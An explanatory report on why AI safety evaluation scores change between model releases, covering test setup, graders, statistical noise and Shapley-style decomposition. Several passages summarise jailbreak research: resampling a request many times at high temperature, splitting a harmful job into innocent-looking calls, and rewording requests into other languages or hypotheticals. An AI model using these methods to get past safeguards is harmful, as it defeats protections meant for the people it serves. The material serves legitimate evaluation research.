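# Attributing Changes in AI Safety Evaluation Scores: The Model or the Test Setup

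## What produces a safety score and what can change it

In a safety evaluation, evaluators give a language model a set of prompts or tasks, judge its responses, and combine the judgements into a score. AI developers publish these scores when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card, and use some of them to decide which safeguards the model needs. The scores are proxies for the risks they are meant to track. For example, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to safety evaluations that evaluators of biological risk measure something intermediate, such as whether a model can supply the relevant information, rather than carrying out attacks.

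Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of 500 harmful requests safely, and its successor, released some months later, scores 84% on a set of the same size. The second run produced 30 fewer answers that a grader counted as safe, 420 instead of 450. The new model may well be less safe, but the developer may also have rewritten the instructions that precede each request, changed the grader, or replaced easy requests with harder ones between the two runs. Some of the gap could also be statistical noise. A reader can't distinguish these explanations from the two percentages alone.

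### One test item, from template to percentage

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source evaluation framework, which is software that runs test items, records the answers and computes the scores. It divides an evaluation into a dataset of items, "solvers" that put each item to the model, and a "scorer" that evaluates the output. Even in the institute's simple introductory example, the model receives more than the text in the dataset. The items are short stories about people who move a sweater while somebody else is out of the room. One solver tells the model to reason step by step, a second calls the model, and a third has it criticise its own answer. The scorer then uses a language model to grade the result.

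A safety item might be a request for fifty comments from invented local residents, to be posted under a news story about a planned clinic. A safe answer is a refusal or an offer to help the user write one comment in their own name.

Each test item starts as a row in the dataset. If an evaluator adds "for a media-literacy class" to that row, the test item changes and very likely becomes harder for the model to refuse. A prompt template adds fixed wording around the row, and a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's text) goes in front. A developer might add its consumer app's system prompt, including the safety rules, to a test that used to run without one.

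What happens next depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that builds its prompts, gives it tools and decides when to call it again. The simplest scaffold sends the request once and takes the reply. A more elaborate one could split the job into fifty calls, each asking for one resident's comment, so no single call looks like a fake campaign. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a web search. If the evaluator adds a tool that posts to a mock comment page, the model can post the fake comments as well as write them. It may then refuse, even if it would have written them without the tool.

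The assembled text then reaches the weights, the billions of numbers set by training, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Further training on borderline requests changes the weights. Sampling settings control how the software picks from those probabilities. At temperature zero it takes the likeliest token each time, while at temperature 1 the model may occasionally comply with a request it nearly always refuses. Moving to a different chip can alter the rounding in the arithmetic, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked and therefore the rest of the answer. Developers do change the serving software or hardware for models already in use. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company sped up the software that serves GPT-5.2 by about 40% without changing the model's weights.

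A token limit caps how much the model can write. If the limit is cut from 4,000 tokens to 500, a model that reasons at length before answering may run out before it writes any comments, and a grader that doesn't check for missing answers will count that as safe. The task settings in Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, also include limits on messages, time and cost.

Once the model has stopped, the software has to find the answer, a step called answer extraction that is easy to overlook. If an evaluator used to pass the whole transcript to the grader and now passes only the final message, the grader may see a report that the file is ready and miss the fifty comments in an earlier message. The grader is whatever decides if an answer counts as safe or correct: a matching rule, a trained classifier, a prompted language model (a "judge") or a person. Its standard can become stricter. In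 September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced its test of influence operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the updated criteria count partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, so a response that supplied ten comments and an apology would fail.

Finally, the framework turns each verdict into a 1 or a 0 and averages them. Someone has to decide whether an item that crashed counts as a failure or is left out of the average. Updates to the framework can also change scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* for Inspect has several entries from October 2026 that could move a score even if everything else stayed the same. One release fixed two matching rules that had awarded a perfect score whenever the expected answer reduced to an empty string. Another changed the order in which some tests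 send text and images, with a warning that their baselines may shift on a rerun.

### The kinds of safety score

The score that fell from 90% to 84% measured refusals, the most familiar kind of safety score. Anthropic's version is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts to which the model responded without facilitating the requested harm. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so Anthropic also reports an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that the model declined to engage with. Both sets of prompts cover sixteen policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic also runs longer conversations in which an older Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The simulated user is part of the test setup, so replacing it with a more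 persuasive model may lower the score.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts to draw harmful output from a model that the grader counts as successful, so a lower number is better. The attacker may reword a forbidden request until the model complies (a jailbreak) or hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for somebody else (prompt injection). The score depends on the attacker's skill and the number of tries each target gets, as well as on the model. An evaluator who allows ten tries instead of one will usually report more successes against the same weights.

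Tests of bias and of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, often use multiple-choice questions. A bias item might describe two people ambiguously, ask which of them did something wrong, and include "cannot be determined" among the options. Because the answer is a letter, a simple rule can grade it, which makes the test inexpensive but vulnerable to clerical faults. According to the UK AI Security Institute, one of Inspect's October fixes stops blank options from shifting the answer letters. The question's format also determines how the answer is graded. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compares multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items, and notes that an extraction rule handles the multiple-choice answers while a judge grades the open-ended ones, so a gap between their scores reflects the whole measuring procedure.

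In an agent test, the evaluator gives the model a computer or a coding environment and either a malicious task or an ordinary task with an opportunity to misbehave, and the grader examines what the model did. The resulting score mixes competence with safety. An agent that attempted the malicious task and failed because a tool crashed can get the same score as one that refused, unless the grader reads the transcript.

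Tests of dangerous capability measure whether a model can do something harmful, regardless of whether it tends to. They count as safety evaluations because developers base safeguards on the results. The standard form in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise. In a small example from the UK AI Security Institute, the model gets a sealed-off Linux machine, a command shell, Python and a prompt telling it to find a hidden string of text. The evaluator sets the number of attempts (three here) and messages (thirty).

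A high capability score is the worrying one, so setup faults that lower the score, such as a broken tool or an overly tight limit, make the model look safer. Refusals have the same effect. When a safety filter blocks a request in Inspect, the item typically scores zero, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* page warns is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task." Refusals also lowered scores in Anthropic's tests on known biological weapons, so Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safety training. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the helpful-only version has different weights, so applying its results to the public model requires a further argument.

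### Where the model ends and the setup begins

From here on, *model* means one fixed set of trained weights, identified by a dated version, and *setup* means everything else in a test: prompts, sampling settings, scaffold, tools, test items, grader, framework and serving hardware. Two products with different names can therefore be one model in two setups. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to vetted organisations with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes their successors in the same way.

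One could instead count the whole product as the model, since the product is what matters to a person typing into an app. The reason to count only the weights is that they carry over when another company buys access and adds its own prompt and tools. Some things are still hard to classify as part of the model or part of the test setup.

Many models let the user choose their reasoning effort, which is how much they reason before answering. This setting is part of the test setup, although training determines what the model does with it. A test script that doesn't specify the effort uses each release's default, so two models can run at different efforts even though nobody edited the script. For example, OpenAI set the default to medium when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Sometimes two models have no setting in common, since some, such as Fable 5.1, are available only with reasoning switched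 on.

Product-level filters are also part of the test setup, although the product that includes them often goes by the model's name. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check requests for restricted biology tasks. When a classifier flags a request, it is passed to a less capable model, Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut these biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The product was still called Fable 5. A biology test run through the public service in July and again in late August could therefore give two different scores without any change to the model's weights.

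Rerouting can also mean that the grader is marking another model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer who uses the programming interface (API) can have blocked requests retried on another model, and the response names the model that answered. Later turns of the same conversation may then go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Outside evaluators of Fable 5 had to decide whether to count the substitute's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes their choice between a "pure" evaluation, which tries to exclude those answers, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. Both are legitimate, but only the pure evaluation produces a score for the model in the sense used here, and it can lack results in the areas where the filter blocks the most requests.

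The opposite confusion arises when the weights change but the name stays the same. OpenAI's API name `chat-latest` points to a recent model from its ChatGPT app, and the company released or updated the snapshot behind that name four times between May and August 2026. OpenAI announces each change, but a test script that calls the name will run on different weights without raising an error. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" names with each new release, gives two weeks' notice by email, and recommends a specific stable model for most production apps.

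Some undated model names, however, refer to a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its undated identifiers, such as `claude-opus-4-6`, refers to a single fixed snapshot. According to the same page, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights can still change, and such an update is the most likely cause when a model with a stable identifier starts to behave differently. A few changes cannot be classified. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts images into a form the model can process, but did not specify whether the fix changed trained weights or only the code around them.

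The drawback of dated versions is that developers retire them. *Clarification needed*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that API access to four dated GPT-5 models would end on December 10, 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page also covers some of the moving names. After a shutdown, outside evaluators can no longer run new tests on the old model and must rely on stored answers.

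### What hangs on the cause

The developer of the model that fell to 84% needs to know the cause to choose a fix. If the weights caused the drop, the developer may need to retrain the model or hold back the release. If a weaker system prompt caused it, the developer can fix the prompt in an afternoon. If a stricter grader accounts for the whole drop, the new model is no worse than the old one, and the old model's 90% was too high.

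When a score for a dangerous capability rises, the cause can affect decisions about earlier models. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and weighs such results with expert testing when it decides whether a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Models that it treats as having this ability get real-time classifiers, access controls and other protections. A new model might pass 0.80 for the first time in a test that also used a better scaffold. If the scaffold caused the rise, the previous model might have passed with it too, and that model may still be on sale with lighter protections. The earlier decision about the previous model stands if the rise came from the new model's weights.

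Claims that a new model is safer than the last one face the same difficulty, because the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two test setups match. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts its harmless response rate slightly below that of its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The Fable 5.1 card includes scores for earlier models and notes that those scores differ from the ones in older cards because of "routine evaluation updates." Anyone who compares an earlier model's score from an older card with the new model's score from the new card is therefore comparing two tests as well as two models. Running both models in both setups, a crossed design, would separate the effect of the model from that of the setup.

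A company deciding whether to deploy a particular product can test it whole, including its filters and prompt, and doesn't need to know which part produced the score until it changes one of them. For this reason, Gringras argues that each configuration needs its own test, and warns against basing a go/no-go decision on a single composite safety number.

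## When two scores can be compared: the theory

A crossed design separates the model from the setup only if all of its scores measure the same thing, and scores with the same name often don't. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They start with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they use these percentages as estimates of the survival rates in the whole patient population. Statisticians call those population rates estimands. If the researchers had instead recorded survival after two years for the new drug and after three for the standard one, the two estimands would differ. Enrolling more patients would then make both estimates more precise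 without making the comparison more useful.

In an attack test, the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds. It depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries each request gets. Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to write all of this down as a "probabilistic threat model". They treat the system prompt, temperature and token limit as part of the target, so they always compare combinations of model and setup.

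On their account, two scores are comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that a difference between the two estimands would be evidence for the claim at issue. Measurement validity means that each score accurately measures its own estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same test on two releases is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing them. If the developer trained the new release on the test items, the test no longer measures what it did before. An evaluator who studies toxic speech in Canada, on the other hand, needs different procedures for English and French, but can still compare the results if one definition of toxic speech covers both.

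The same distinction applies to changes that developers make to their tests. When Anthropic began to count partial help as harmful in its influence-operations test, it changed the definition of a harmful answer and therefore the estimand. When the UK AI Security Institute fixed matching rules that could award a perfect score by accident, it improved the measurement and left the estimand the same. Evaluators can in principle correct old scores for a known measurement error, but after a change of definition they have to grade the old answers again.

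### One attempt against the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues reanalyse a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023 to show how a difference in estimands can go unnoticed. The comparison tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from Meta. One attack, GCG, ran a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to each harmful request, then took one answer from the model. The other, Generation Exploitation, varied the sampling settings. It collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising answer for the judge. The published success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

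An attack with 392 tries has a large advantage over an attack with one. If the model complies with a request with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the counting mattered by taking 49 answers at each of the 49 settings, using 100 harmful requests and two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero. Even a 2% chance per attempt gives a 63% chance that at least one of 49 attempts succeeds.

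Converting a one-attempt rate into a best-of-many rate requires knowing how the model's chance of complying varies between requests. A model that always complies with 20 out of 100 requests and always refuses the other 80 scores 20% on one attempt and still 20% on the best of 49. A model that complies with each request one time in five also scores 20% on one attempt, but practically 100% on the best of 49. Both measures are legitimate, but comparing one with the other is a mistake. The best-of-many rate is the relevant one for a determined attacker who can keep retrying, while the one-attempt rate is closer to what a casual user would meet.

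Repeating a request many times is a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another jailbreak study and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, without a jailbreak, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study reached 88% on this model, but that study used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

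The same 160 requests also illustrate a failure of measurement validity. Some ask for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the developers' policies forbids. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. If a developer trained its next model to stop refusing harmless requests, the attack success rate on such a set would rise, so the improvement would look like a loss of safety.

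### What grader errors do to a score

Two tests with the same estimand can still produce different scores if their graders make different mistakes. A grader's hit rate is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. For a test with one attempt per request, the expected score is:

observed rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

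Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests. A grader with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 will report a score of 0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%. If the evaluator switches to a grader with rates of 0.60 and 0.02, the score drops to 7.8%. The model seems much safer, although it hasn't changed. The second grader misses four in ten harmful answers, but its score is closer to the true 10% because its misses and false alarms partly cancel.

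Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This correction, usually called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), gives 10% for both graders in the example. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled. This adds uncertainty to the corrected score, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way of choosing what to label that narrows the confidence interval.

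The correction works poorly for a weak grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to dividing by the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. An error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.2 points after the correction if the hit rate is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05, but five points if they are 0.50 and 0.30.

The same paper notes that evaluators can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the grader errs equally on all of them. Under that assumption, a grader that flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones can't reverse a ranking on average, but it does shrink the gap between models. If two models have true harmful rates of 10% and 20%, the first of the graders in the example will show a gap of 8.5 points and the second a gap of 5.8.

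If the grader's error rates differ between models, the ranking can flip. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of requests. With a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the grader gives A a score of 13.5%. Model B gives harmful answers to 12% of requests but surrounds them with warnings, so the grader's hit rate on B is only 0.70 and its false-alarm rate is 0.03. B's score is 11.0%, which makes it look safer than A. Correcting B's score with the error rates measured on A lowers it to 7.1%, even further from the true 12%.

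A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still give them different scores when their true attack success rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each one's answers correctly. It misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second, so the expected scores are 46% and 60%.

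Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a published case in which Andriushchenko and colleagues used two judges to score the same attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. These four numbers aren't enough to tell which judge was wrong, or whether both were. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report the judge's accuracy separately for each model they test.

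Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge's biases matter less when the question is whether a model has changed, because biases that are the same before and after the change cancel in the comparison, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. The formula supports this for the direction of a change. However, the measured size is still too small, and the argument fails if the judge reads the new model's writing style differently.

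### Dividing a change between the model and the setup

Suppose now that the estimand and the grader's errors are the same for both models, and that an evaluator has run each model in each setup. These are the percentages of safe answers:

| | Old setup | New setup | Effect of the new setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| New model | 91 | 84 | −7 |
| Effect of the new model | +1 | −1 | Interaction: −2 |

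The developer's system cards would show only the 90 and the 84, a fall of six points. One way to work out how much of the fall is due to the model is to change the model and the setup one at a time. If the model changes first, the score rises from 90 to 91 and then falls to 84 with the new setup, so the model's share is +1 and the setup's is −7. If the setup changes first, the score falls from 90 to 85 and then to 84 with the new model, so the model's share is −1 and the setup's is −5. Both pairs of shares add up to −6, and the data give no reason to prefer one order over the other.

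In bank forecasting, analysts face the same problem when they explain the gap between two forecasts by replacing the inputs one at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that the credited amounts add up to the whole gap in every order, but that the amount credited to each input can change materially with the order. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in economics. The usual remedy in both fields is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. In the example, this credits 0 to the model and −6 to the setup.

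The new model's Shapley value of 0 does not show that it behaves like the old one. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), an analysis of simulated consumer choices, warns that a Shapley value near zero can arise in two different cases. The paper therefore also reports each change's effect when no other change is present and what the complete version loses without it. In the example, these numbers are +1 and −1 for the new model, whereas both would be zero for a change that did nothing.

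The interaction is the amount by which the model's effect differs between the setups, here −1 minus +1, or −2. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) distinguishes between decomposition, which lists the interactions separately, and attribution, which assigns one number to each factor. The six-point fall decomposes into +1 for the new model alone, −5 for the new setup alone and −2 for the interaction. Splitting the −2 equally between the two factors gives the Shapley values of 0 for the model and −6 for the setup. Decomposition is more useful for a safety decision because attribution doesn't show that the new model scores higher than the old one in the old setup but lower in the new setup.

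Some interactions come from the measurement. If one grader shows a gap of 8.5 points between two models and another shows 5.8, changing graders produces an interaction of 2.7 points even if both models behave as before. A reversal such as the one from +1 to −1 can't arise this way, as long as each grader has the same error rates on both models.

A full cross soon becomes expensive. If the developer changed the system prompt, scaffold, grader and framework along with the model, there are 2^5, or 32, combinations to run. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is safer today can run both in the new setup, where the old model scores 85 and the new one 84. Running the old model in both setups gives the same answer, because the setup change accounts for five of the six points and leaves −1 for the model. Neither shortcut tests the new model in the old setup, where it would have come out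 ahead.

### Noise, pairing and equivalence

One-point differences like these would be too small to distinguish from chance in a test of ordinary size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. For a test that scores each answer 0 or 1, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically differs from its true value by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. With 500 items and a score of 90%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs, it is 1.9 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.7 points.

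If a score falls from 90% to 84% on two separate sets of 500 items, the interval around the six-point fall is ±4.2 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be anywhere between about two and ten points. The interaction combines the noise of four runs, so its interval is wider, at ±5.8 points with 500 items per run. Narrowing that to ±2 would require more than 4,000 items per run.

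These figures assume that the items are independent. An evaluator who translates 500 requests into seven languages has 3,500 items but less information than 3,500 separate requests would provide. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

Kaplan checked the noise directly by asking each of 40 combinations of model and settings the same questions twice. Nothing changed between the two samples, so the true difference was zero. The scores on one set of 180 questions still typically differed by about three points.

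Evaluators can reduce the noise considerably by giving both models the same items and comparing the answers item by item. Suppose the old model answers 450 of 500 requests safely and the new model answers 420 safely. Between the two, 40 requests went from safe to unsafe and 10 went the other way. The models agree on the remaining 450 requests, which therefore add almost nothing to the noise. The interval around the six-point fall shrinks from ±4.2 to ±2.7 points. This comparison is impossible if the developer has replaced the items.

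Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because another sample of questions could be harder or easier. Across many model pairs, Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers to each question helps a great deal. On a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing or averaging, but by only 2 to 4 points with both. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference with one answer per question is about the same as that of a single model's score. Wang's data come from tests of ability such as coding and mathematics, so the rule may not hold as well for refusals.

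Lowering the temperature also reduces the variation between answers, but Miller advises against it because it can change what the test measures. A model that complies with a request 40% of the time at its normal temperature may never comply at temperature zero.

A difference within the noise doesn't show that two models are equally safe, because a small test can miss a real difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Showing that two scores are practically the same requires an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, say two points, and then tests whether the true difference is above −2 and whether it is below +2. The scores pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. If two independent 500-item runs both score 90%, that interval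 is ±3.1 points, so they fail. They would need at least 1,220 items each to pass.

Gringras set the margin at two points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. One scaffold in the study lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. This result was both statistically significant and equivalent to no change, which means the effect is probably real but, on average, too small to matter.

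Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates margins from its results and calls them "exclusion bounds". These rule out effects beyond a certain size, but they don't establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable. Kaplan reports the same kind of bounds. Such bounds are still much more informative than saying only that a test found no significant change.

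### Shares of variance and the generalizability coefficient

Researchers sometimes measure a factor's importance by its share of the variance in the results, which can make a serious effect look trivial. For example, one setup might produce 500 answers of which 90% are safe, and another 500 of which 84% are safe. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so individual answers vary widely around the 87% average, with a variance of 0.113. The difference between the setups contributes only 0.0009 of that, or 0.8%, even though a developer might hold back a release over a six-point fall.

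Averaging can hide even larger effects. In the Gringras study, scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variance. But on one set of sycophancy questions, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8, which averages to an increase of one point. So even if scaffolds explain little of the variance, that is no reason to skip testing a particular model in a particular scaffold.

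The generalizability coefficient, which comes from educational testing, answers a different question. Suppose evaluators tested the same models again under other conditions that they consider equally acceptable, such as different prompts or graders. Would the differences between the models stay the same? Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, defines the coefficient for tests that use a language model as the judge:

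generalizability coefficient = variance between models / (variance between models + relative error variance)

Relative error is anything that changes how the models compare with one another, including interactions. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat 0.8 as adequate. Suppose the models' true averages and the interaction between model and setup each have a variance of 9, or a typical spread of three points. A test with one setup and unlimited items has a coefficient of 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5. Averaging over four setups reduces the interaction variance to 9/4, which raises the coefficient to 9/(9 + 9/4), or 0.8.

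Adding more items can't remove the interaction. Anand shows this for judges, using 350,000 gradings of general answer quality. On MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, the coefficient with a single judge could not exceed 0.60 when the pool of acceptable judges included nine models, some of them weak or old. With a pool of six current models, the ceiling was 0.80. The coefficient therefore depends on which conditions the researcher counts as acceptable, and it is hard to interpret if a report leaves them out. The grading format mattered even more. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of rating each one, the ceiling rose to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

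Changes that shift every model's score by the same amount don't affect the generalizability coefficient. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends this coefficient for rankings and a stricter statistic, the dependability coefficient, when the level of the score matters. The level matters for fixed thresholds, such as the 0.80 that Anthropic uses on its virology tasks, and for any comparison between an old score and a new one when the two tests used different prompts.

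Both coefficients also depend on how much the tested models differ. Even a very precise test will have a low coefficient if the models are nearly identical. The estimate is also very uncertain when only a few models are tested. Gringras, for example, obtained 0.25 with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

### Whether a model can be safe on its own

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call a model safe or unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, it doesn't. In their main example, a phishing email may only remind somebody of a deadline and ask them to click on a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop the model from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from writing emails at all. Likewise, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology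 questions. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners, and that testers shouldn't ask whether somebody can misuse a model, because somebody always can.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection. They also accept that some content, such as sexual material involving children, is harmful in any context, so it is important to train models to refuse to produce it. Agents have weakened the phishing example since they wrote the essay in March 2024, because an agent that writes the email and also builds the fake login page can infer the email's purpose. The argument still holds when the attacker splits the work into innocent-looking pieces.

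*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its context, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a similar line. Traditional safety engineers assess a system where people will use it, so they test a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this downstream safety. Work on general-purpose models usually looks at upstream properties, which don't depend on one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

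Claims about a model's weights are most clearly needed when a developer publishes those weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can drop the system prompt, remove the filters and build a new scaffold, and the developer has to decide on the release before most of those setups exist. Testing the developer's own product isn't enough to make that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend assessing the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. This is a comparison between models, even if the answer depends on the kind of misuse and the defences already in place. Their argument is strong against calling a model safe without mentioning any context, but much weaker against claiming that one model is safer than another in a stated range of contexts.

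Kaplan's experiment shows why the range matters. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. For one copy, all the training answers were correct, and for another, 75% were subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked both copies about unrelated behaviour, such as whether they would turn down resources that their task didn't require. With reasoning switched on, the copy with harmful training gave the safe answer 1.2 points less often, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. In this crossed design with two models and two setups, the interaction is −29.2 points. Anyone who runs the model can turn off its reasoning to save time or money.

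"Safer in this setup" is therefore a modest claim, and a paired test of both models in that setup can support it. That claim is enough for a company that controls its own product and retests after each change. To claim "safer across setups", an evaluator must say which setups count and how to combine them. An average suits a developer who knows roughly how often customers use each setup. If the developer uses an average, a high generalizability coefficient means the ranking probably extends to similar setups. For open-weight models, the worst case may matter more, because an attacker will look for the setup in which the model is least safe. In Kaplan's experiment, the gap averages 15.8 points over the two reasoning settings, which is far too pessimistic with reasoning on and far too optimistic with it off.

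## Controlled experiments on prompts and test scenarios

Many researchers have kept a model's weights fixed and changed only the text of a test, so that any difference in scores beyond the noise comes from the text. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of test questions, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, without changing their meaning. This moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open-weight model, by up to 76 percentage points. The effect persisted in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. The formats that suited one model were a poor guide to those that suited another, so Sclar and colleagues questioned comparing models in a single arbitrary format.

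Rewording prompts has similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

Newer models are steadier on average, but rewording a question can still change their answer. In *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, models solved the original and reworded problems at similar rates, but DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash solved both versions of a problem noticeably less often than they solved either version considered separately. The gap was only 0.76% for GPT-5.5, which is encouraging but covers one model on one kind of mathematics. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) reports tests of seven models on elementary questions, such as whether "North" belongs to a list of compass directions. In one class of plain-language templates, no template worked perfectly for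 all seven models, and more templates worked perfectly for exactly one model than for any larger number of models.

### Rewording harmful requests

The same pattern appears in safety tests. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Averaged over the models, the share of harmful answers was between 8% and 13% for every form.

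The averages hide a difference in how two models ranked in each language. In standard English, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 14.9%. In Chinese, the figures were 13.5% and 7.8%. An evaluator who tested in only one language would have missed this reversal. Gemini also refused less often in Chinese (58.6% of requests, against 71.4% in English) while giving fewer harmful answers, so a test that counted only refusals would have made it look less safe in Chinese.

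Between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the standard wording but a harmful one in at least one of the others. This share can only rise as researchers add wordings. To test whether extra attempts alone explained the result, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording to two of the models five times at temperature zero, and none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe. The wording therefore made the difference, at least at that temperature. Rewording also caused new refusals for 6% to 18% of a separate set of 250 harmless requests. The five models are now old, and three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

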